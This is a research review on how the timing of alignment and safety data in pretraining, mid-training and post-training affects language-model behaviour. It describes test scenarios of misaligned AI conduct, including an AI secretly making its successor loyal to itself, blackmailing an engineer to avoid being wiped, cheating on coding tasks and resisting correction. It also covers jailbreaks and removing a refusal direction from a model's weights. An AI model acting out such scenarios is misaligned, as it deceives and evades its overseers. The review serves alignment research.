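The web contains much fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, and a model trained on this text might learn to predict such conduct from an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The models then answered 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that the AI pursues its own ends against its developers' intentions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

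For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents include research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots. The team had no documents written for the 1,503 textbook questions, to test whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

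| Timing of the documents | Synthetic tokens | Good conduct, article questions | Good conduct, textbook questions | Bad conduct, article questions | Bad conduct, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 39.6% | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Throughout | 5.5B | 9.2% | 5.9% | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5B | 6.0% | 4.3% | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Last billion tokens | 0.5B | 0.9% | 0.6% | 73.5% | 67.9% |

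Later documents had a larger effect in both directions, even though there was less of this text. But the team changed both the timing and the concentration. In the last row, synthetic documents made up half of an extra billion tokens added after mid-training, compared with about 1% of the text in the other conditions. Tice and colleagues call these tokens the final 1% of training, but they are closer to 0.2% of the total. Given the recency effect, we would expect such a high concentration just before the test to have a strong effect.

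The difference between the second and third rows is harder to explain. Both models trained on the same mixture during mid-training, and they differ only in that one had already trained on 5 billion tokens of similar documents. That extra exposure weakened the final effect. With documents about bad conduct, the model with more exposure chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that trained on them only in mid-training. Its rate fell early in mid-training, although the share of such documents stayed the same, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. A model that already predicts a kind of document well gets only small gradients from more of it, which might explain the weaker effect but not the fall.

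Post-training changed the ranking. The team fine-tuned every model on 2.15 million conversations, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better answer in each of many pairs. Afterwards, the model trained on good-conduct documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, up about 4 points. The model that saw them only in the last billion tokens did so 15.2% of the time, up about 14 points, so the late documents lost much more of their effect. The prompts differed before and after post-training, but both models got the same ones. Tice and colleagues attribute such rises to a mismatch in subject, because their documents concern deception and power-seeking by AI, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concern users who ask for dangerous or toxic material.

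A gap of two points is too small to rank the two timings, because the team trained only one model per condition and the error bars cover only different wordings of the questions. Adding an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the first model's rate to 9%, a bigger change than the timing made. With the same instruction, the model trained without synthetic documents was at 34%. The documents therefore had a lasting effect, and adding them late produced most of that effect with a tenth of the data. Adding them late also takes much less compute to try, since the developer can start from an existing base model. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by two points when the documents were added late and by four points when they were used throughout.

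Bad-conduct documents had less predictable effects after post-training. The model trained on them throughout ended up less misaligned than the model trained without synthetic documents, but inserting them late could leave a lasting increase in misalignment. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, the same documents could be useful when they appear early in a run but harmful when they are added late.

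In other mid-training tests, the team used long fiction, which worked much less well than the main documents. The fiction included public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a kind AI companion. Most of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, and these stories had little in common with the situations in the questions. The large effects in the table may therefore depend on using documents that closely resemble the test.

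### Safety data from four starting points

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful requests from users rather than an AI's own plans. The team trained four models, each with 1.7 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens. Three trained on ordinary text that a classifier had rated safe until the team began adding safety data, at 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. The fourth trained on the safe text throughout. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to keep the facts and explain the dangers, conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and moral education. In one version of the experiment, the team also scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model would learn to predict it when a text turned dangerous.

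This marker allows a second way of generating answers. In ordinary sampling, the model draws each token from the ten most likely candidates, favouring likelier ones. SafeBeam instead develops ten answers in parallel and drops the half that, by the model's estimate, are most likely to lead to the marker. The team measured how often the models complied with harmful requests before and after standard post-training, and again after fine-tuning on GSM8K's school maths problems. Fine-tuning on harmless material like this can weaken a model's refusals. The table gives the start that led to the least compliance with harmful requests.

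| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Attack with optimised text added to the request | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

According to the abstract, earlier interventions generally make models more robust, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) cites the paper for the same conclusion. Most of the SafeBeam results support this. But under ordinary sampling, which is closer to how people use chatbots, the best models had first trained on safe text for at least a fifth of the run. An intervention that starts at 20% can reasonably be called early, but not one that starts at 60%.

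Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data may work better once a model has a basic grasp of language and the world, because otherwise the model learns shallow rules. SafeBeam, by contrast, relies on a dependable link between the marker and harmful content, so it should benefit from as much training with the marker as possible. A linear classifier applied to the models' activations separated safe from unsafe text most accurately when training with the marker had started at 0% of pretraining, which supports this second idea.

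However, an earlier start also meant more safety data. A model that started at 0% trained on it for two and a half times as long as one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more data did not consistently produce a safer model. This is a good argument that quantity is not the only cause, but with one pretraining run per starting point, the irregular pattern could also come from chance. The error bands for ordinary sampling come from generating answers five times, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

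Early safety data didn't make the models noticeably worse at helping with harmless requests. With ordinary sampling, starting the safety data at 0% or 20% slightly increased the share of these requests that the models answered. With SafeBeam, starting early led to a few more unnecessary refusals, but the answers the models did give were more often helpful.

### First-person reflections from the start

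In both of these experiments, the models given the material early were also given more of it than those given it late. Minder and colleagues kept the amount equal, using a different kind of data. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power, then had a language model comment on 51 million documents in light of it. The comments, which they call reflections, are in the first person and average 53 tokens. They inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after a special marker that later introduces the assistant's turns in conversation. The model can't use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it still learns to predict the original text.

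Reflections add up to 2.7 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus. Half of the annotated text, by token count, comes from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. Most of these flags were probably wrong, since a stronger model that checked 975 documents with the highest harm score judged 61% harmless and only 2.7% severely harmful. The reflections therefore cover a lot of ordinary text, including source code and advertising.

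The five main models each have 3 billion weights. One trained on reflections throughout, one only in mid-training, one at both times, and one never. For the fifth, the team left out the training signal from the flagged documents altogether. Mid-training was the final stage, in which the learning rate fell to zero. To match the material, the team brought back every annotated document in that stage but trained the model only on the reflections, since it had already trained on the documents. The team then fine-tuned all five models on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers that a language model had written to fit the constitution.

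Minder and colleagues used three kinds of test. Multiple-choice questions checked whether the models picked the one action out of four that fits the constitution. AIRiskDilemmas, a set of moral dilemmas with two possible actions each, measured how often the models chose a risky one. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them or keep the drug available. The third kind of test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

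In the dilemmas, the model trained on reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them only in mid-training, which did no better than the model trained without any. The first model also led by 14 points on the 217 hardest constitution questions. But the model with reflections only in mid-training was at least as resistant to jailbreaks. Minder and colleagues attribute this to recent exposure strengthening the refusals that the model then learned in post-training.

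In smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the leads were only about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hardest constitution questions. Minder and colleagues argue that small experiments may underestimate how much early data helps. That is plausible, but the trend is based on only two scales, with one run per condition at each. The larger models also had five times as much training data, so the experiment can't show whether model size or length of training mattered more.

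The reflections didn't reduce every kind of risky choice. In dilemmas about resisting human attempts to change or correct the AI, the model without reflections made the fewest. Some categories contain as few as 61 dilemmas, so this could be noise. It still deserves a closer look, because a model with firmer values may also be more likely to resist correction.

The mid-training condition had a disadvantage unrelated to timing itself, because the model saw the reflections at a lower learning rate. The rate for the average reflection was about 50% of its peak in mid-training, where it fell steadily to zero, compared with about 95% when reflections were spread evenly over the run. The mid-training model therefore made smaller updates on the same reflections, although it also had less time to forget them.

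The late model's other disadvantage is that it trained on the reflections alone. In a test at the smaller scale, the team kept the reflections throughout pretraining but removed the training signal from the text of harmful documents. The resulting model did little better on the constitution questions than one without reflections. Learning a document and its reflection together therefore seems to help, and the late model never did this. However, unlike the model in this test, the late model had trained on the documents earlier. Training a late model on both the documents and the reflections would show how much of the 19-point lead comes from this difference.

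### The match with post-training

The gap on the dilemmas was small until post-training. At the end of pretraining, the model trained on reflections throughout chose the risky action 2.8 points less often than the model trained without any. After fine-tuning on answers written to fit the constitution, the gap was 18.2 points. On the constitution questions, the gap grew from 3 points, which chance could explain, to more than 11.

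To find the cause, Minder and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same user prompts but the original answers from public datasets. The special benefit of early reflections in the dilemmas then largely disappeared. The researchers call the missing step persona binding. On their account, pretraining teaches the model to write as many different characters, including the author of the reflections. Fine-tuning on answers in that author's voice leads the model to treat that character as the assistant. Fine-tuning on answers in another voice leaves the character in the model but doesn't bring it out in conversation. Using the same special marker in pretraining and post-training made little difference, so the wording and values of the answers seem to matter more than the marker.

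Another test supports this account. The team removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then tested each model on prompts where that article was relevant. Averaged over five articles, the model with reflections throughout cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning. The model without reflections had never seen the article and never cited it. The assistant's answers therefore drew on something from pretraining, though recalling an article's number is closer to remembering a fact than to holding a value.

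For jailbreaks, the answers used in fine-tuning mattered much more than the timing of the reflections. Attacks on the five smaller models succeeded 14% to 19% of the time with matching answers and 35% to 44% of the time with the original answers. Differences among the models, with or without reflections, were small by comparison. Increasing the share of safety examples in fine-tuning also reduced successful attacks, but most of the reduction came from the first 5%. Varying that share from 0% to 60% had little effect on the dilemma results, where the models with early reflections stayed ahead.

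This makes the results of Tice and colleagues easier to interpret. Their post-training covered little of the conduct that their documents described, and both their models trained on good-conduct documents became more misaligned during post-training. A closer match between the two might have preserved more of the documents' effect, or revealed a difference between timings that the mismatch hid. Their data don't show which timing a closer match would have favoured.

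### Refusals and values after further training

A company that adapts a chatbot to its own subject often trains it further on material unrelated to safety. Minder and colleagues imitated this by training their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The models complied with about 2% of a set of plainly harmful requests before this training and between 20% and 60% afterwards. Including reflections throughout pretraining gave no clear protection against this increase.

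The models also did worse on the constitution questions and in the dilemmas, but the models with early reflections kept their lead. The team reversed most of the damage with replay, mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning, one for every 20 chemistry examples. Harmful compliance returned to about 2%, and the models recovered on the value tests too. Replay had similar benefits for facts and skills in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Marek and colleagues. In this study it worked for every model, so a developer who can replay safety data may have less need for early reflections, at least to prevent harmful compliance.

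Part of the decline on the constitution questions came from a change in how the models answered. After the chemistry training, they tended to begin a sentence instead of giving a letter. In one model, the combined probability of the four answer letters fell from 60% to 14%. The team had to reword the question to get a usable score, so these tests measure how a model handles the format as well as its values.

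The team also tried to disable refusals directly. Earlier research had found that refusing depends heavily on a single direction in a model's activations, so they removed that direction from the weights. All the models became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. But the models with early reflections still did best on the constitution questions and in the dilemmas. Refusing a harmful request and choosing a principled action therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms, which would also explain why the best timing for one isn't the best for the other.

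### Why the experiments disagree

Tice and colleagues found that adding value-related documents late in training was nearly enough, but doing so had almost no effect in the dilemmas used by Minder and colleagues. Unequal amounts of data can't explain this difference. The model trained on the documents throughout had eleven times as many as the model that got them late, yet it gained only two points. With equal amounts, late insertion would probably have looked even better.

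A more promising explanation is how closely the training data resembles the test. For every article question, Tice and colleagues had thousands of documents about an AI in nearly the same situation. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, and neither they nor the fine-tuning conversations target the dilemmas. Late data may be enough to teach a model what to do in a familiar kind of situation, while a general outlook that carries over to new situations may take longer exposure. The weak effect of the novels with AI companions fits this explanation, as do the jailbreak results, since post-training included direct practice at refusing harmful requests.

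The textbook questions are evidence against this explanation, because late documents worked just as well on them even though none of the documents targeted them. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, about the same kinds of AI risk and in the same two-choice format. The textbook questions differ less from the training data than a decision about a drug trial differs from a comment on a web page.

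Literary form probably matters less. Minder and colleagues found that third-person reflections gave little benefit on the constitution questions, but early data does not seem to need a first-person voice. The documents used by Tice and colleagues were mostly about AI systems in general, and they had large effects when the prompt identified the model as an AI. The text has to connect the conduct to the model, which it can do by describing what AI systems do or by sharing the model's voice.

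Scale doesn't explain the disagreement either. In Minder's experiment, the advantage of early reflections grew with scale, but Tice and colleagues trained a model more than twice the size of Minder's larger one on a similar amount of text and found little advantage in starting early. The experiments also differ on how early and late exposure combine. In Tice's base models, earlier documents weakened the effect of later ones. In Minder's models, reflections in mid-training reduced risky choices from 67% to 57% if the model had seen reflections throughout its earlier training, but had little effect otherwise.

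All of the "early" conditions continued to the end of pretraining, so a model with reflections from the first token also trained on them during the final decay of the learning rate. Its advantage could come from starting early, or from training on the reflections for longer and alongside a wider range of text. With the settings of the 3-billion-weight model, the averaging formula for AdamW implies that an update's direct contribution fades over about 50,000 updates, a fifth of the run. The first reflections would therefore leave little direct trace in the final weights, although they could still influence how the model learned from later text. None of the experiments included a model that trained on the material only early in pretraining, so they compare long exposure with late exposure and can't establish that a critical early period exists.

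None of the teams repeated a pretraining run with a different random order to see how much these measures vary. Chance variation between runs could plausibly explain a two-point difference, but it would be surprising if it explained a 19-point lead, particularly since both models with early reflections had that lead.

Small models answering the two-choice and four-choice questions can be strongly biased towards whichever option comes first. In the constitution test, Minder's models picked the first letter about 95% of the time when asked to answer directly, so the team compared the probabilities of the options across different orders. Tice and colleagues also averaged over both orders. These corrections remove the bias, but a choice between letters still doesn't show what a model would do as an agent with tools and a long task. This matters to laboratories that have begun adding alignment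 data in mid-training, because their models work as agents.

### When traits first appear

Early data might have a special influence if a model forms its traits early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the first signs of four traits in 17 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with people regardless of the truth), rudeness and humour. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue texts about a character called Alex, who either has the trait or has its opposite. A separate model filtered out incoherent continuations and those that didn't express the intended character. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

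v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the team added it to the activations h while the model was writing:

h ← h + cμv/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical size of the activations and c sets the strength of the push. If the vector captures the trait, the model should express it more strongly, even in response to a neutral prompt.

The method first worked after about 0.22% of pretraining (13 billion tokens). The traits may have appeared earlier, but the model couldn't yet write well enough for the test. Steering towards evil had nearly its full effect almost at once, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because evil is common online and easy to imitate, whereas humour requires a better command of language.

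Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the fully post-trained assistant, but their cosine similarity to the vectors at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 0.3 is far more than chance would produce, but the directions still differ considerably. The content of the traits also changed as training went on, with the evil continuations more often involving cruelty for its own sake and the sycophantic ones less often avoiding a problem by being indirect.

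Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the earliest stages of pretraining are the natural place to influence such traits. (Moskvoretskii also co-led the work on reflections.) But they didn't change the training data, so their experiment can't show that early data has more influence than late data. A persona vector shows that a model can express a trait when pushed, but the model may not be inclined to express it, just as an author can write a convincing villain without being inclined to act like one. A model may need a working idea of cruelty to recognise and avoid it, so an early evil vector isn't in itself a bad sign.

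Results from a second model also make early vectors look less permanent. In Apertus, an open Swiss model with 8 billion weights, the team could extract vectors from the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. In Olmo 3, early evil vectors kept working, but DPO greatly reduced how strongly they could steer the model. Later training can therefore still greatly change a trait that appears in the first 1% of training.

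## What survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training comes after pretraining, so a strong enough recency effect would make the order of the pretraining data irrelevant to how the finished assistant behaves. But post-training starts from the pretrained weights, which may limit what the model can learn at that stage and how long it retains it. Other companies also fine-tune finished assistants, so the original developer's post-training isn't always the last stage.

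### Moving specialised data earlier

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on a small specialised dataset such as music, and then fine-tuned them on a different subject, such as chemistry. In some runs they also mixed some or all of the specialised data into pretraining.

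When every model trained on music in the second stage until its loss stopped improving, all of them ended that stage about equally good at it. After the third stage, which trained them on chemistry, models had forgotten less about music the more of it they had seen during pretraining. A developer who tested the models only before the third stage would have missed this benefit. Early exposure also helped when the second stage taught models to follow instructions, and in models with 1 billion weights.

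The models with early exposure had trained on more music in total, so in a second experiment every model made exactly one pass over the music data, split between pretraining and the second stage. Models that saw a larger share during pretraining were worse at music right after the second stage but better after the later fine-tuning on chemistry. This is unusually good evidence that timing matters, because the amount of data was the same. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, which makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after fine-tuning. But they also report that retention kept improving as the early share rose. They present the effects as loss curves without a summary number, and they didn't test reinforcement learning.

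They explain the result with a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is a product of two weights:

s = w₁w₂

The gradient for each of w₁ and w₂ is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither changes. In this model, pretraining without music leaves the music-specific features at zero, so the second stage has to alter features that music shares with other text, and the chemistry stage then overwrites them. If music makes up a fraction α of pretraining and a feature has strength β in music, its effective strength in the mixture is αβ. When β is large, even a small α lets the model learn the feature. Chemistry text doesn't activate that feature, so fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change it. Real networks rarely have features at exactly zero, and post-training can teach them new things, so the theory probably describes a tendency and not a strict limit.

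Christina Baek and colleagues tested early exposure on a larger scale in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, using specialised datasets of about 300 million tokens each. For some models they used a dataset only in fine-tuning, and for others they also included it as up to 5% of the pretraining mixture. They fine-tuned every model until its test loss stopped falling. The last column of the table shows how far the smaller model closed the gap with an ordinary model of 3 billion weights.

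| Dataset | Reduction in final test loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

Loss fell only slightly, but accuracy rose by up to 6 points on a maths test and 4 points on a music theory test. Replaying web text during fine-tuning helped the ordinary models, but they still performed worse.

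The proposed explanation is that early exposure reduces overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. When music made up 5% of the pretraining data, a model went through the music dataset 33 times in pretraining, yet it overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model training on the music for the first time. The general text mixed in with the music seems to have limited memorisation. Too much repetition was still harmful, so smaller shares of music worked better in longer runs.

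Baek and colleagues advise adding specialised data as early as possible, but one of their results suggests the opposite. With a music dataset of only 30 million tokens, making it 1% of the last 20 billion tokens worked better than including it from the start. They attribute this to excessive repetition in the early runs. But the late schedule used 200 million tokens of music data, the same amount as the smallest early share they tried, which was 0.1% of 200 billion. Both schedules repeat the dataset about seven times, so repetition alone can't explain why the late one did better. Adding data late may be better for learning a subject, while adding it early may help a model retain the subject through training on something else. Feng and colleagues measured this retention.

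### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when further training disturbs them. The paper calls this elasticity and derives it from the link between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. This is the model's loss on that token in different units, so lowering the loss shortens the code. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, and the total code is shortest when the model favours the largest dataset.

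Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a little further training data. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, the theorem is roughly

dγ₂/dl ≈ k × dγ₁/dl, with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, further training damages the model's fit to the alignment text about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

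The theorem treats the three datasets as one combined corpus and ignores their order. It therefore implies that alignment data would be equally fragile if a developer mixed it into pretraining, which conflicts with the music experiments. Taken literally, it also implies that a small set of conversations could hardly change a model, except in contexts that pretraining text never covers. It predicts that the model's fit to both the pretraining data and the alignment data gets worse, and a model can lose its alignment training faster than its pretraining without moving back towards its original behaviour.

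Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Some fall was to be expected, because the second dataset taught the opposite behaviour, but it is surprising that more training on the first left a model worse off.

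In another test, they saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier answers may simply have been easier to predict. The chemistry test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is better evidence of drift, because training the models on material unrelated to safety made them comply with far more harmful requests.

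### Critical periods

Early data might also have lasting effects if a network became less able to change as it trained. People who start a second language as children usually master it better than those who start as adults, and adults who move abroad rarely lose their first language. Researchers disagree about whether this critical period arises because the brain matures or because of learning itself.

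Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in two models with 125 and 137 million weights. They trained the models either on German or Finnish and then English, or on both languages together, with 600 million tokens per language and six passes over each. The models learned English at least as well when it came second as when they learned both languages together, but they lost nearly all of their first language once it stopped appearing in training. Increasing the training to 48 passes per language didn't help them retain it.

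A human-like pattern appeared only when the team added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the first language:

loss = loss on second language + λ × penalty

A larger λ preserved more of the first language but left the model worse at the second. This is evidence against the idea that any successful learner develops a critical period. It is weaker evidence about pretraining runs, because the team restarted the optimiser for the second language, whereas late pretraining often uses a much lower learning rate, as in the plasticity-window experiments.

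Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report the opposite result, which they call primacy bias. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights at a constant learning rate. The first half of training used either English or other data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half was always 75% English. The models that started on other data finished with a higher loss on English. But English made up only about 38% of their training data, compared with 88% for the models that started on English, so the amount of English could explain the difference. Their remedy replaces 30% of updates with English examples throughout training, which raises the English share to about 56%, so its effect could also come from the amount of English. In small image networks, which had a similar imbalance, the effect shrank as the networks got wider. Frontier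 models may therefore have little primacy bias, even if the effect is real.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that lost their first language but kept traces of it after an abrupt and complete switch to another. The traces remained even though nothing in the models reduced their ability to learn. The paper's explanation is that later learning builds on earlier structure, which then becomes hard to change.

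### Alignment documents before reinforcement learning

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested training models on alignment documents between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, a second on their documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

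After reinforcement learning, the three models still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. The models did not differ significantly on average in tests of how they work as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that check whether they cheat. On most of the conversation tests, alignment improved during reinforcement learning, and this improvement was larger than the effect of the documents.

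OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped the model learn good conduct from reinforcement learning by making alignment a more prominent concept for it. The documents seem to have had a lasting effect, but mostly in situations close to the ones they described. The result may also depend on the type of document, since these were all fictional scenarios. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

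Anthropic had better results with different material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that an engineer who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The team trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories that showed AI systems behaving admirably but weren't about blackmail. After a short stage of ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

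The team then applied reinforcement learning to versions of a smaller model trained with and without the constitution documents. The versions trained with the documents remained better aligned and continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions to maths and coding problems. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

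They think the blackmail came from a gap in post-training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation with tools and a dramatic plot, the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI systems in stories. In a related test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits Minder and colleagues' persona-binding account, since the good conduct seems to be tied to one character.

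### How much contrary evidence it takes

Chloe Li and colleagues train a model on documents about its specification, which describes how it should behave, before alignment fine-tuning. They call this model spec midtraining, and found that it can influence which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, then tested how easily later training can remove it.

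In their invented setting, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that, for example, gives priority to qualified crews with less work that year. The team trained models with up to 110 billion weights on documents about AI dispatchers motivated by either profit or the charter, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. If it had trained on profit documents instead, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

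Replacing 164 of the examples, 2% of the fine-tuning set, with ones that favoured the other motive reduced those figures to 13% and 46%. Most conditions had only one run, but chance is very unlikely to explain changes this large. So few examples may have had such a strong effect because they were the only ones in the set that distinguished between the motives. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

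The documents also helped with rules that fine-tuning left out. When the team fine-tuned models on examples covering five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses without showing an AI applying them. In a second test, using the rules of an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some rules made models worse at following the rest.

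Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence further. Baines and colleagues tested this on another model, with 26 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 points. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, the difference was 8 points, and models with and without the documents mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

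### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers to the developer's problems. In a basic version, the average update is in the direction

E[R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to problem x, and R(y) is the reward. The average is over answers drawn from the model. Two models that differ after pretraining will therefore train on different text even if they get the same problems in the same order. Each update also changes the answers that come next, so the developer no longer fully controls the order of the training data.

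This means earlier training limits which skills reinforcement learning can strengthen. If a model finds the right approach to a problem once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of including it. If it finds the approach once in a hundred attempts, about 100 of the 10,000 will include it, and reinforcement learning can make it more common. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore proposes choosing mid-training data for the skills it makes available to reinforcement learning, not just for its immediate effect on benchmarks. The results of Runwal and colleagues are consistent with this, since most models without the added mid-training stage stayed near zero on a difficult maths competition.

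An existing lead can also last through at least the start of reinforcement learning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with 100 billion tokens of mid-training led by 2.0 points on a software engineering test after supervised fine-tuning, and by 2.6 points after 20 updates of reinforcement learning. Twenty updates are too few to show whether the lead would last through a full run.

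The effect on dispositions depends on what earns a reward. Some developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point during reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model satisfies

π_new(a)/π_new(b) = π_old(a)/π_old(b) × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

for any two answers a and b. If both earn the same reward, the model's earlier preference between them survives unchanged. Suppose a model favours a over b by 9 to 1, but a earns 0.1 less. With β at 0.02, the probability of a falls from 90% to about 6%. Without a penalty, even a smaller difference in reward could eventually reverse the preference.

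The crew experiment shows how hard it is to make rewards neutral between motives. The correct choice was the same under both, so the reward should not have favoured either. But finding the cheapest crew only requires comparing costs, while following the charter requires applying several rules in order. A model that followed prices probably made fewer mistakes and so earned more reward. Baines and colleagues didn't establish that this was the cause, but it would explain why models with different mid-training ended up behaving alike.

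### Whether the last stage dominates

The strongest evidence for the last stage's influence is how little data it needs. In the crew experiment, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct in their staged dilemmas from 22% to about 1% by fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of conversations where the model gives thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Late training can also generalise widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data. These improvements held up under adversarial pressure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, harmful fine-tuning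 also eroded the traits less, so early data isn't the only way to make a disposition durable.

Early data may still matter. Post-training can't cover every situation, and where it gives no clear guidance, the model has to rely on what it learned earlier. The name test at Anthropic and the charter clauses missing from fine-tuning are examples. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI still had a large effect after post-training. But most of this evidence comes from documents added shortly before post-training, so it supports the claim that pretraining data matters, but not that such data has to come early in pretraining.

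The music experiments are the best evidence for starting early, because they held the amount of data fixed. But they used small models and measured loss on music, so they may not apply to honesty or willingness to accept correction. No experiment described so far has given models the same alignment data at different points in pretraining and then put them through large-scale reinforcement learning. Testing durability would also require fine-tuning the resulting models on unrelated material and checking how their behavior changes.
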